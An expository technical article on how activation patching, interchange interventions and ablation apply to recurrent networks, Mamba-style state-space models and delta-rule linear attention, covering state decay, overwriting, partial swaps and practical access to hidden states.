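# Causal interventions in recurrent and state-space sequence models: what activation patching and ablation can and cannot show

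## Recurrent models, state-space models and the logic of intervening on them

Activation patching and ablation are methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output. A researcher runs the network on an input, alters one of its intermediate values (an activation), and measures how the output changes. Researchers refined both methods on transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. When a transformer processes a token (a word or a fragment of one), a mechanism called attention gives it direct access to every earlier token. Recurrent networks and state-space models carry information forward in a fixed-size memory, which they rewrite at each token, rather than accessing earlier tokens directly. Intervening on that memory is therefore different from intervening on a transformer's activations, and the same experimental result can have a different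 meaning.

### How the models store, forget and read

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one token at a time. Its memory after token $t$, the recurrent state $h_t$, depends on the memory before that token and on the token itself:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A recurrent model applies the same function $f$ at every step to a state of fixed size, so information from the first sentence of a document must be preserved through thousands of applications of $f$ to be usable ten pages later. A transformer avoids this constraint by keeping separate entries for every earlier token, but its memory grows with the text. Recurrent architectures differ mostly in their choice of $f$.

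The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, computes it in four lines (leaving out bias terms):

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each entry to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The vectors $z_t$ and $r_t$ are gates, learned factors that depend on the input and set how much passes. If an entry of $z_t$ is 0.9, the state keeps a tenth of its old value there and takes nine tenths from the candidate $\tilde h_t$, so writing to an entry of a GRU's state always erases the old value in the same proportion. (Some implementations swap the roles of $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$.) The gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. Later layers receive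 $h_t$ unfiltered.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, carries two states. Its cell state follows $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$, where the forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are independent. Its hidden state, $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, is the cell's gated output to the rest of the network. Both states carry forward to the next token, so swapping $h_t$ but not $c_t$ replaces only part of the memory.

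State-space models, or SSMs, drop the nonlinearity between one state and the next. In Mamba, the SSM that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, each layer has $E$ channels, and each channel has its own small state of $N$ numbers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write out the update for channel $e$, which comes to this:

$$h_{t,e} = \bar A_{t,e} \odot h_{t-1,e} + \bar B_{t,e}\, x_{t,e}, \qquad y_{t,e} = C_t \cdot h_{t,e} + D_e\, x_{t,e}$$

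$$\bar A_{t,e} = \exp\!\big(-\Delta_{t,e}\exp(A_{\log,e})\big), \qquad \bar B_{t,e} = \Delta_{t,e} B_t$$

The recurrence is called selective because the layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the positive step size $\Delta_{t,e}$ from the current input. The step size controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how strongly it writes the new input. With $\exp(A_{\log,e}) = 1$, a step of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state, while a step of 3 keeps about 5% and writes the new input thirty times as strongly. $C_t$ determines what the layer reads from the state, so information can stay there for many tokens without affecting any output if the $C_t$ of those tokens doesn't pick it up. The last term, $D_e x_{t,e}$, bypasses the state.

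This recurrence is one part of a Mamba layer. The layer projects the residual stream (the running sum, at each token, to which every layer adds its output) along two paths. On the first path, a short convolution blends each token with the three before it, and a nonlinearity then produces the $x_{t,e}$ that enters the recurrence. The second path produces an output gate. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, write the layer's output as $o_t = W_o(s_t \odot g_t)$, where $s_t$ is the result of the recurrence and $g_t$ is the gate. Within a layer, information can therefore pass between tokens through either the convolution or the recurrence, so the layer's full recurrent state includes the convolution's buffer of recent tokens. Because the gate multiplies $s_t$, an entry of $g_t$ near zero keeps the corresponding entry of $s_t$ from reaching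 the rest of the model.

The notation can be confusing, because patching $h$ is a different experiment in different papers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use $h$ for the recurrent state, which runs along the text within one layer, while Sharma and colleagues use it for the residual stream, which runs up through the layers at one token.

Linear attention arrives at a recurrence from the transformer's side. Each token yields a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, and the layer keeps one matrix $S_t$ in place of a growing list of keys and values. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, put the main variants into a common notation that starts from the plain form:

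$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

Reading with a query $q$ returns $\sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$, so a query that matches one key and is orthogonal to the others gets back that key's value. Nothing ever leaves the matrix. If the model writes a second value under the same key, a later read returns the sum of both, and once there are more keys than dimensions they cannot all be orthogonal, so reads start to mix values. Mamba-2 multiplies $S_{t-1}$ by a decay factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, which fades every association at the same rate. The delta rule makes a targeted edit instead:

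$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

If the key $k_t$ has unit length, reading the new state with it gives $S_t^\top k_t = (1-\beta_t)\, S_{t-1}^\top k_t + \beta_t v_t$. At $\beta_t = 1$ the new value replaces the old one, at $\beta_t = 0$ the old one stays, and values under orthogonal keys don't change in either case. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with decay. Kimi Delta Attention gives each key channel its own decay rate, and Gated DeltaNet-2 adds separate gates for erasing and writing, which the earlier versions controlled with the single number $\beta_t$. These choices determine whether a value inserted into the state persists, fades or gets overwritten by a later token.

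Hybrid models mix recurrent or state-space layers with attention layers. Information from early tokens can therefore reach later ones through attention as well as through the fixed-size state, and attention layers can still access earlier positions when an intervention changes a recurrent layer.

### Why decoding a fact is not enough

The easiest way to study what a state contains is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the state, such as whether the subject of the sentence was plural. High accuracy shows that the state and the property are correlated, but not that the model uses the property. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a representation may hold the information by coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model has learned.

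Suppose one entry of a recurrent state records whether the text began with a capital letter, and every weight leading out of that entry is zero. A probe will decode capitalisation perfectly, but deleting the entry will not change any output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) makes the argument formally by constructing a small network in which a probe detects information that has no effect on the output. Recurrent states probably make it easier than most activations do to mistake decodable information for information the model uses. A state is a compressed record of everything before it, so traces of almost any recent property may be decodable from it, whether or not anything downstream uses them.

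### Ablation, patching and the indirect effect

The alternative is to change the activation and look at the output. Ablation removes the information that an activation carries. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on some other input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. A recurrent state is a partial exception, because these models usually begin a text with a state of zeros, so zeroing the state midway resembles restarting that layer. Zeros and averages can both produce an off-distribution state, which the model doesn't reach on ordinary inputs. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models that score other models'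 answers, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. A resampled value comes from a real run, but it may still be unnatural in combination with the other activations in the new run.

Zero and mean ablation also don't show which information in an activation mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations carry the information that the text is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Removing an activation hurts the answer if any of this mattered. Activation patching replaces the activation with the corresponding one from a run on a second prompt, which the researcher picks to differ in only one way. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the question the same, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence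 changes the language.

A standard activation patching experiment needs three runs, and Sharma and colleagues applied it to Mamba without changing its logic. The clean run uses a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", with the answer "basketball". The corrupted run replaces Jordan with Pelé, so the model answers "soccer". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, but the researchers overwrite one activation with its stored value from the clean run and let everything downstream compute as usual. If the model now answers "basketball", that activation carried information that distinguishes Jordan from Pelé and that the model uses.

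The usual score is the normalised indirect effect, the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the clean prompt's answer. To take invented numbers, let "basketball" have a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, and let a patch to one layer's output at "Jordan" raise it to 0.35. Then

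$$\text{IE} = \frac{0.35 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = \frac{0.30}{0.75} = 0.40$$

and the patch has recovered 40% of the gap. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, but nothing confines the score to that range. A patch that makes the right answer even less likely gives a negative score. A small denominator inflates everything: with 0.30 in the clean run and 0.28 in the corrupted run, a patched probability of 0.31 scores 1.5. This is one reason to test only facts that the model clearly knows.

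A patch's score also depends on the output measure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two candidate answers, and normalises it in the same way. If "soccer" has probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.45 in the clean, corrupted and patched runs of the example, the same patch scores 0.53 on this measure and 0.40 on the other.

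Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, inserting the corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how far the answer's probability falls. This is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda call the reverse direction "noising" and the original one "denoising". In the invented example, noising might lower the probability of "basketball" only from 0.80 to 0.68, a loss of 0.12, or 16% of the 0.75 gap. This is consistent with the same activation recovering 40% of the gap under denoising.

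### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Neither implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. In the first, component C fires only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour. In the second, C fires if either A or B does. Restoring A alone is enough to restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone has no visible effect because B still makes C fire. Patching single components in only one direction will therefore miss A and B in one of these circuits.

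Both patterns should appear in the architectures above. Mamba's output gate behaves like the first circuit. If the clean prompt gives $s_t = 1$ and $g_t = 1$ in some entry and the corrupted prompt gives 0 for both, then restoring $s_t$ alone yields $1 \times 0 = 0$. A sweep that only restores single components would therefore give the recurrence's output a score of zero there, even though corrupting that output in the clean run would destroy the signal. Real gates take intermediate values, so the effect is usually partial. A hybrid in which a recurrent layer and an attention layer both supply the same fact behaves like the second circuit, and removing either layer alone may have little effect.

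"Sufficient" here means sufficient given everything else in the run. The corrupted prompt about Pelé still contains "professionally played", and the patched model still gets the question from those words. A restored activation in a late layer also reflects the clean versions of all the earlier computations that fed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary transformer that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Restoring one component at a time identifies only the neuron, while corrupting one at a time identifies the whole circuit, which consists of the neuron, the head and both word embeddings. A table in the *reward-lens* documentation pairs noising with "necessity" and denoising with "sufficiency". This is a useful shorthand, but both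 hold only for the prompts tested.

Each direction of intervention misses different things, so one positive result is fairly weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, sets four conditions for accepting a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. This standard is demanding but reasonable for the recurrent-model experiments.

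### Interchange interventions and the origin of the methods

Patching can show that an activation affects the output, but not what the activation represents. An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what it represents. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be following and matches an activation to one of the algorithm's variables. They then swap the activation between two runs and check whether the output matches what the algorithm produces when the same swap is made to the variable.

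Geiger and colleagues illustrate this in the 2021 paper with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$, stores the sum at some location, and then adds $z$. The test is to run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. If the location held only $x$, the output would be 9, and if it held the complete sum, 15. All three differ from the original output of 6, so a test that counted any change as a success would not distinguish between them.

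Real networks seldom match an algorithm on every pair of inputs, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define interchange intervention accuracy in *Causal Abstraction* as the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Researchers can swap a whole activation or only a subspace of it, which is a set of directions that they can learn from data.

The methods come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020. When they changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" rose from about 0.14 to about 13.1. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the text and setting the neuron to the value it would have had with "man". *Neural Natural Language Inference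 Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) used interchange interventions on BERT, a transformer, and Geiger and colleagues turned them into a general method a year later. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced factual recall by adding random noise to the words that name the subject and restoring one state at a time. They reported the effect without normalising it. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, a little under half.

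Early intervention studies included recurrent networks. Vig and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues altered the hidden states of a recurrent language model and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on a logical inference task with several quantifiers per sentence. Using interchange interventions, they found part of the hypothesised algorithm in BERT and none of it in the LSTM. But the LSTM reached only 46% accuracy on the test set, against 88% for BERT. A network that hasn't learned a task is unlikely to contain the algorithm for it, so the negative result for this LSTM is very weak evidence about recurrent networks in general.

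## What swapping a recurrent state does and does not establish

A multi-layer recurrent model carries one state per layer from each token to the next. A researcher can swap all of these states between a clean run and a corrupted run, or only some of them. Swapping all of them succeeds regardless of what the model has learned, so only partial swaps are informative. The result of a partial swap depends on how long a change to one layer's state lasts and whether any part of the model uses it.

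### The model unrolled over time

We can draw a model with two Mamba layers as a row of copies, one per token, from left to right. Within each copy, the computation runs up through the residual stream to the next-token prediction. Only the recurrence and the convolution connect the copies, and they link each layer only to the same layer in later copies. This gives five places to patch in each layer at each token.

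| Place, at token $t$ | What it depends on | What a patch there can change |
|---|---|---|
| Layer input | Residual stream at $t$ | The whole layer at $t$, and later tokens through the convolution and the recurrence |
| Convolution output | Layer inputs at $t$ and the three tokens before | The layer's output at $t$, and later tokens through the recurrence |
| State of the recurrence | The previous state and the convolution output at $t$ | The layer's output at $t$, and later tokens through the recurrence |
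| Output gate | Layer input at $t$ | The layer's output at $t$ |
| Layer output | The gated read-out at $t$ | The residual stream at $t$, and later tokens only through the layers above |

Some results follow from this architecture alone. Layer 2 is the top layer, so patching its output at an early token can't change any later prediction as long as the text stays fixed. A heat map of these effects will show zeros there for every model built this way.

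The places also differ in how cleanly they isolate one operation. The convolution's output also determines the step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$, so a patch there changes how much of the old state the layer forgets, as well as what it writes and reads. Overwriting the residual stream to patch one layer's input would also change the input of every later layer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by copying the value and patching only the copy that the layer receives.

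Information from an early token can reach a late one through the recurrence in layer 1, in layer 2, or partly in each. If the tokens are ten steps apart, the information can move up from layer 1 to layer 2 at any of eleven positions, which gives eleven routes. Swapping layer 1's state between the fifth and sixth steps intercepts the five routes on which the information is still in layer 1, but misses the six on which it has already moved to layer 2.

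### Why a complete swap must succeed

Let $\Sigma_t$ stand for everything the model carries out of token $t$, which is the recurrence's state and the convolution's buffer in both layers. At the next token, layer 1 computes its output and its new state from its own part of $\Sigma_t$ and the token's embedding. Layer 2 does the same with its part of $\Sigma_t$ and the residual stream that layer 1 has updated. Nothing else enters, so there are fixed functions $F$ and $G$ with

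$$\Sigma_{t+1} = F(\Sigma_t, x_{t+1}), \qquad \text{prediction}_{t+1} = G(\Sigma_t, x_{t+1}).$$

Since the model computes each later step by applying $F$ again, $\Sigma_t$ and the later tokens together determine every later state and prediction. Suppose a researcher copies all the states after "Michael Jordan" into the run on Pelé and then feeds in "professionally played". From that point the patched run performs the same calculation as the clean run, so it gives "basketball" the same probability and the normalised indirect effect is exactly 1. A network with random weights would also reproduce its own clean run, so this result is not evidence about how a trained model stores athletes' sports.

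In a hybrid, $\Sigma_t$ must also include the attention cache, which holds the keys and values of every earlier token. If the two prefixes differ in length and the attention layers use token positions, the position count must also come from the donor. Swapping all of a hybrid's recurrent states but not its cache is informative because the attention layers can still retrieve the recipient's original text.

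The convolution's buffer, which holds the last few inputs, is easy to forget. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) includes those inputs in its formal definition of a Mamba block. If the researcher in the example swaps the recurrence's state in every layer directly after the name but leaves the buffers alone, the buffers still hold the layers' inputs for "Pelé". The convolutions then mix those inputs into what the recurrences write over the next three tokens. This could happen in practice. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the convolution in layer 39 of mamba-370m moves names one position forward, so swapping that layer's recurrent state immediately after the name would be one token too early.

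A complete swap still tests the patching code, because any score other than 1 (beyond rounding) means that something is missing from the swap. It also provides a reference point for more limited edits. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compares its own edit with a transplant of the donor's whole cache.

The same work gives an example of a patch that looked selective but had in effect replaced the text. The prompts described objects changing places, and the experimenters transplanted activations from a donor history into a recipient history. In their first design, the histories differed in the last swap of objects, and the patch covered the line describing that swap. After the patch, the model placed all 144 affected objects in their donor locations. But when asked what the last swap had been, it named the donor's pair of locations in all 48 cases. The experimenters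 discarded the design because the patch had changed the event itself, and the new locations followed from that. Their next design included questions whose answers should not change, such as what the text said about the first swap and where the unaffected objects were. Such questions would be equally useful for swaps of recurrent states.

The experiments also showed that when the model reasoned in writing before answering, it re-read the history and reversed the transplant's effect. A hybrid could do the same through its attention layers. A purely recurrent model has no record of the text outside its states, so after a swap in every layer it has nothing to re-read.

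### What a partial swap adds

If swapping one layer's state is enough to change the answer, that layer held sufficient information at that moment, given the recipient's other states and the later tokens. The architecture does not guarantee this result. But the swap doesn't show where the model computed the information. Layer 1 might identify the athlete at "Jordan" and pass the result directly to layer 2, so that by "played" the answer changes when layer 2's state is swapped but not when layer 1's is. As with any resampled activation, the combination of states from two runs may also be off-distribution.

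Researchers can also vary the depth at which the swap starts. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) does this in transformers with prefix patching, which replaces the representations of all tokens up to $t$ at one layer. The layers above then compute their keys and values for those tokens from the replaced representations, so the patch is equivalent to swapping the attention cache of every layer above the patched one. At the bottom of the network, it is equivalent to changing the text, so it is guaranteed to succeed. The recurrent counterpart would swap the states of all layers above a chosen one, and the interesting result would be the depth at which the swap stops working.

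### How long a difference lasts

Call the state of one Mamba channel $h_t$ in the unpatched run and $h'_t$ in the patched run, and let $d_t = h'_t - h_t$. The later tokens are the same in both runs, and a patch to this layer changes nothing in the layers below. The layer therefore receives the same later inputs in both runs, and it computes the same $\bar A$ and the same writes from them, since these depend on its input and not on its state. Subtracting one update from the other cancels the writes and leaves

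$$d_{t+n} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \bar A_{t+i}\Big) \odot d_t .$$

If $\bar A$ is 0.9 at every token, a difference of 1 between the patched and original states shrinks to $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ after ten steps. At 0.5 it shrinks to about 0.001. For half of the difference to remain after a thousand tokens, the average decay factor has to be about 0.9993. So a patch a few words before the answer may change the answer while the same patch a paragraph earlier does not, even if the layer held the information both times.

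The average does not show sudden losses. With $\exp(A_{\log}) = 1$, the product equals $\exp(-\sum \Delta)$, where the sum is over the step sizes of the intervening tokens, so a single token with a large step size can remove most of the difference. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found disproportionately large step sizes at the start-of-text token and at line breaks in four Mamba and Mamba-2 models. In the channels or heads with these large step sizes, a difference could persist through a long sentence and then mostly disappear at the line break.

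The difference remaining at step $t+n$ changes what the layer reads from the state by $C_{t+n} \cdot d_{t+n}$, which the output gate then scales. Up to this point, the effect is proportional to the difference the patch introduced, so doubling that difference doubles the effect. This proportionality fails in the layers above because their changed inputs lead them to compute different step sizes and gates. If the model is generating text, one changed word also changes the patched layer's input, and the derivation no longer applies.

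A GRU isn't proportional even within one layer, because its gates depend on its state:

$$d_t = (1 - z'_t)\odot h'_{t-1} - (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z'_t \odot \tilde h'_t - z_t \odot \tilde h_t .$$

The patch changes $z$ and $\tilde h$ as well as $h$, so their terms do not cancel in the difference between the patched and unpatched runs. For example, suppose a GRU has a one-dimensional state, a candidate value that is always 0 and an update gate $z_t = \sigma(4h_{t-1})$. An unpatched state of 0 stays at 0. If a patch sets the state to 0.1, the gate is about 0.60 and the next state is 0.040. If a patch sets it to 1, the gate is about 0.98 and the next state is only 0.018, so the larger patch leaves a smaller difference after one step. LSTMs have the same problem because their gates also depend on the previous hidden state. In these networks, a researcher has to run the patched model forward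 to find out how long a difference lasts, and the result for one donor may not hold for another.

### How the delta rule overwrites a difference

Decay shrinks a difference without regard to what the later text is about. The delta rule is targeted, so its effect on a difference depends on the keys of the later tokens. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, derive how a difference between two states moves through such a layer. Their differences are rounding errors from storing the state at low precision, but the algebra is the same for a patch. For identical inputs and gates, a difference $E$ between the two state matrices follows

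$$E_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, D_t\, E_{t-1},$$

where $D_t$ is the decay and $k_t$ is the new key. The new value $v_t$ cancels, because both runs write it. The update erases the part of the difference along $k_t$ just as it erases an old value, and leaves the orthogonal part to decay alone.

Suppose the state holds only one value per key, $\beta_t = 1$, there is no decay, and the patch has changed the value under the key $(1,0)$ by 1, so the patched and original states differ by the vector $(1,0)$. A later write under the same key erases this difference, while a write under $(0,1)$ leaves it unchanged. A write under $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with both keys, turns it into $(0.64, -0.48)$. The difference shrinks overall, but reading with the key $(0,1)$, which the patch had not affected, now gives a value that is off by $-0.48$. Partial overwriting can therefore spread the effects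 of a patch to associations that the researcher meant to leave alone.

Yao and colleagues measured how much this erasure matters in Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention layers. They put one rounding error into the states of 32 heads at step 256 and replayed the next 7,936 updates with keys, values, queries and gates recorded from real text. In a control version, the correction step read the error-free state, so only decay could reduce the error. The squared output error over the remaining text was 26.82 times as large as in the normal replay for 6-bit rounding and 18.65 times as large for 8-bit rounding. In another test, the average effect of a single error on the read-out fell below 5% of its initial size over steps 129 to 1,024. These rates are only a rough guide to patches, because a rounding error has no particular meaning, while a patch might change an important fact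 that the model keeps under a key later tokens rarely use.

Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent variant, is an exception to the rule that differences can only shrink between writes. It reads old content for erasure along a gated version of the key but applies the change along the original key. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* that this mismatch can enlarge the state. For example, with the key $(0.71, 0.71)$ and an erase gate that acts only on the first coordinate, one erasure turns the difference $(-1, 1)$ into $(-0.5, 1.5)$, increasing its length from 1.41 to 1.58.

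Zhang and colleagues also tested this on a text that had made a training run fail. They kept the first 64 updates and switched off all later writes, so the state followed the same equation as a patch difference. The state decayed in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, while it kept growing in Gated DeltaNet-2. This is an extreme case, but it means a large late effect in such a model could come from amplification rather than from the importance of the patched information.

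### Four readings of a null effect

If a researcher swaps one layer's state and the answer stays the same, there are at least four possible reasons:

- The information was absent. The two runs' states in this layer were the same at that moment, or differed only in ways that have no bearing on the answer.
- The information had decayed. The states differed at the time of the swap, but the difference had shrunk to almost nothing by the time the model needed it.
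- A later token overwrote it, through a write under a similar key in a delta-rule model or a single very large step size in Mamba.
- The model did not read it at that moment. The difference was still there, but the later tokens' $C_t$ or queries didn't pick it up, or the output gate was closed.

In a model with a linear recurrence, a researcher can tell these apart by recording the two states, the decay factors and the read vectors, then calculating how the difference between the states carries forward at each step. A patch can have no effect at one token and still change the output at the next. Suppose one channel's difference is $(1, 0)$ and the next token has read vector $C = (0, 2)$. The effect on the layer's read-out is zero. If the token after that has $C = (1, 0)$, the same difference, ignoring decay, changes the read-out by 1. When the calculation shows a sizeable change in the layer's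 output but the model's answer doesn't change, the explanation lies further up the network, perhaps in a second copy of the information.

The size of a patch is a poor guide to the size of its effect, because a model can read some parts of its state much more strongly than others. Yao and colleagues ranked the key rows of the state matrices by their influence on the next read-out, then used separate text to test perturbations of equal size on different rows. In Qwen3.8-27B, perturbing the most influential eighth of the rows produced 117 times as much squared error in the next read-out as perturbing the least influential eighth. In Kimi Linear, a hybrid that uses Kimi Delta Attention, the ratio was 35.

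The measured effect also depends on the site chosen within a layer. When Jiang and Zhang perturbed the input-dependent step size of certain Mamba-2 heads, the model's loss changed by at most 0.16 nats (the natural-log unit of prediction loss). Suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. One of their perturbations zeroed only the input-dependent part of the step size, leaving a learned constant, so the heads could still write to their states. Someone who perturbed only the step size would probably have concluded that these heads hardly mattered.

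### What else comes along with a state

It is tempting to read a patching result at "played" as a result about the word "played". Unrolling the Mamba update shows why this is wrong:

$$h_t = \sum_{i \le t} \Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \bar A_j\Big) \odot \bar B_i x_i .$$

The state at token $t$ is a weighted sum of what every token up to $t$ has written. The information in a patched state may therefore come from any of those tokens, not just the one where the researcher took the state. The convolution makes the source even harder to identify, because each token's write already includes information from neighbouring tokens. To test a particular source token, a researcher would have to change only that token's contribution to the sum.

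The layer also applies the same weights at every token, so if a swap works at token 12 and fails at token 20, the difference lies in what the state contained or how the model used it at later tokens. Even so, evidence from a related architecture suggests that a state from one time step may not be able to replace a state from another, even if it encodes the right fact.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same stack of layers repeatedly to the whole input, so the recurrence runs over passes rather than tokens. The models started from an entity in an invented knowledge graph and followed a list of relations. In one model, the current entity is represented at the position where the answer is read out. Replacing the whole activation there in one example (the recipient) with the activation from another (the donor) made the model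 apply the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity. This worked in 100% of cases at the fifth relation and 95.2% at the fourteenth, beyond the lengths seen in training. Simple copying can't explain this, because the predicted answer depended on both the donor's entity and the recipient's relation.

Even so, Liang and colleagues warn that a whole-state swap may transfer several properties at once. In another of their models, a score for how well the model predicts the next entity was 0.650 when the current entity had just been computed. After further passes, the score fell to 0.038, although the model's output layer could still decode the current entity with 96.9% accuracy. The researchers estimated a single direction from the difference between fresh and aged states. Adding it to the aged state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031.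 The activation therefore encoded both the entity's identity and whether the next step could use it, and a whole-state swap would transfer both.

Mamba and LSTMs may not have the same "fresh" and "aged" directions, but the general problem still applies to them, because a recurrent state contains the topic, the syntax and the recent words along with the fact under study. A swap may succeed partly because of any of these. A swap may also fail when the donor state contains the right fact, because the next step can't use it in that form, which is a version of the fourth reading above. Taking donor and recipient states from the same point in closely matched sentences reduces these risks, and swapping only a subspace reduces them further.

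### Getting access to the state

All of this assumes that the researcher can see and change $h_t$, which fast implementations usually don't allow. The standard approach for linear attention, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe it, splits the text into chunks and computes all interactions inside a chunk as matrix products in fused GPU programs. The recurrence runs only between chunks. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 640 tokens yields ten states per head, and the other 630 are never computed. Mamba's original fused scan does compute each state, but it keeps the intermediate ones in fast on-chip memory and doesn't write them out. Older networks have a milder version of the problem. PyTorch's standard LSTM module returns the top layer's hidden state at every token but the cell states only at the last one.

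Memory use is one reason for these designs. Yao and colleagues count about 37.7 million numbers in the recurrent states of Qwen3.8-27B, which take up 151 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Saving the states at every token of a 100-token prompt would take 15 gigabytes.

The simplest way around this is to run the model one token at a time, as it runs when generating text, and edit the stored states between tokens. A swap after token $t$ comes too late to change the prediction at $t$, so swapping states after the last word of the prompt has no effect on the next word. For a swap at a single token, it is faster to run the prefix at full speed, stop at $t$, swap the final states and resume. Changing a state before the layer reads it requires an implementation that exposes the state at each token, such as the MambaLens library that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used.

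Researchers can also replay a single layer outside the model. Yao and colleagues recorded the inputs and gates of Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers, ran the recurrence separately and checked that the unmodified replay gave the same read-outs as the original. This works because the gates don't depend on the layer's own state, so it would fail for a GRU, whose gates do. The replay also shows only the effect on that layer's read-out. To find out whether the model's answer changes, researchers have to run the layers above again.

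## Removing units, heads and layers

Ablation is simpler than activation patching because it doesn't need a second prompt or a matching donor state. If removing a part destroys a skill, the trained model depended on that part. In a recurrent network, what the model loses depends on when the part is removed, because a recurrent part supplies some of its own input at the next token.

### Ablating a part that feeds itself

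Suppose an LSTM unit stores the grammatical number of a subject. In "the boys near the car greet", it writes "plural" into its cell at "boys" and holds it there with a forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0. Its output gate opens at "car", where the model predicts the verb. A researcher can zero the unit's cell state or its hidden state over different parts of the sentence.

| Set to zero | At "near" only | From "near" onward | Throughout the sentence |
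|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state $h_t$ | The cell keeps the number and passes it on at "car" | The cell keeps the number but can't pass it on | The same, and earlier words also lose the unit's output |
| Cell state $c_t$ | The number is gone, because no later step rewrites it | The number is gone | The unit never stores the number |

Zeroing the cell only at the first "the" would change nothing, because the subject hasn't appeared yet. Repeating this one-step ablation at each word therefore shows when the cell holds the number. Ablating the cell throughout the sentence can't show this, because failing to write the number, failing to hold it and failing to pass it on all produce the same wrong verb. Comparing the two ablations can also help detect another unit that copies the number into this one at every step, because the cell would then recover right after a one-step ablation but not during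 one that lasts the whole sentence.

In an SSM, clearing the state once restarts the layer from that token. Clearing it before every update is equivalent to setting $\bar A$ to zero, so the layer still passes on the current token and whatever the convolution mixes in. Zeroing the layer's output removes that as well, but leaves the state intact inside the layer, where it can't affect the rest of the model. The ablations of large models below remove outputs, attention weights or whole layers, and none clears a recurrent state.

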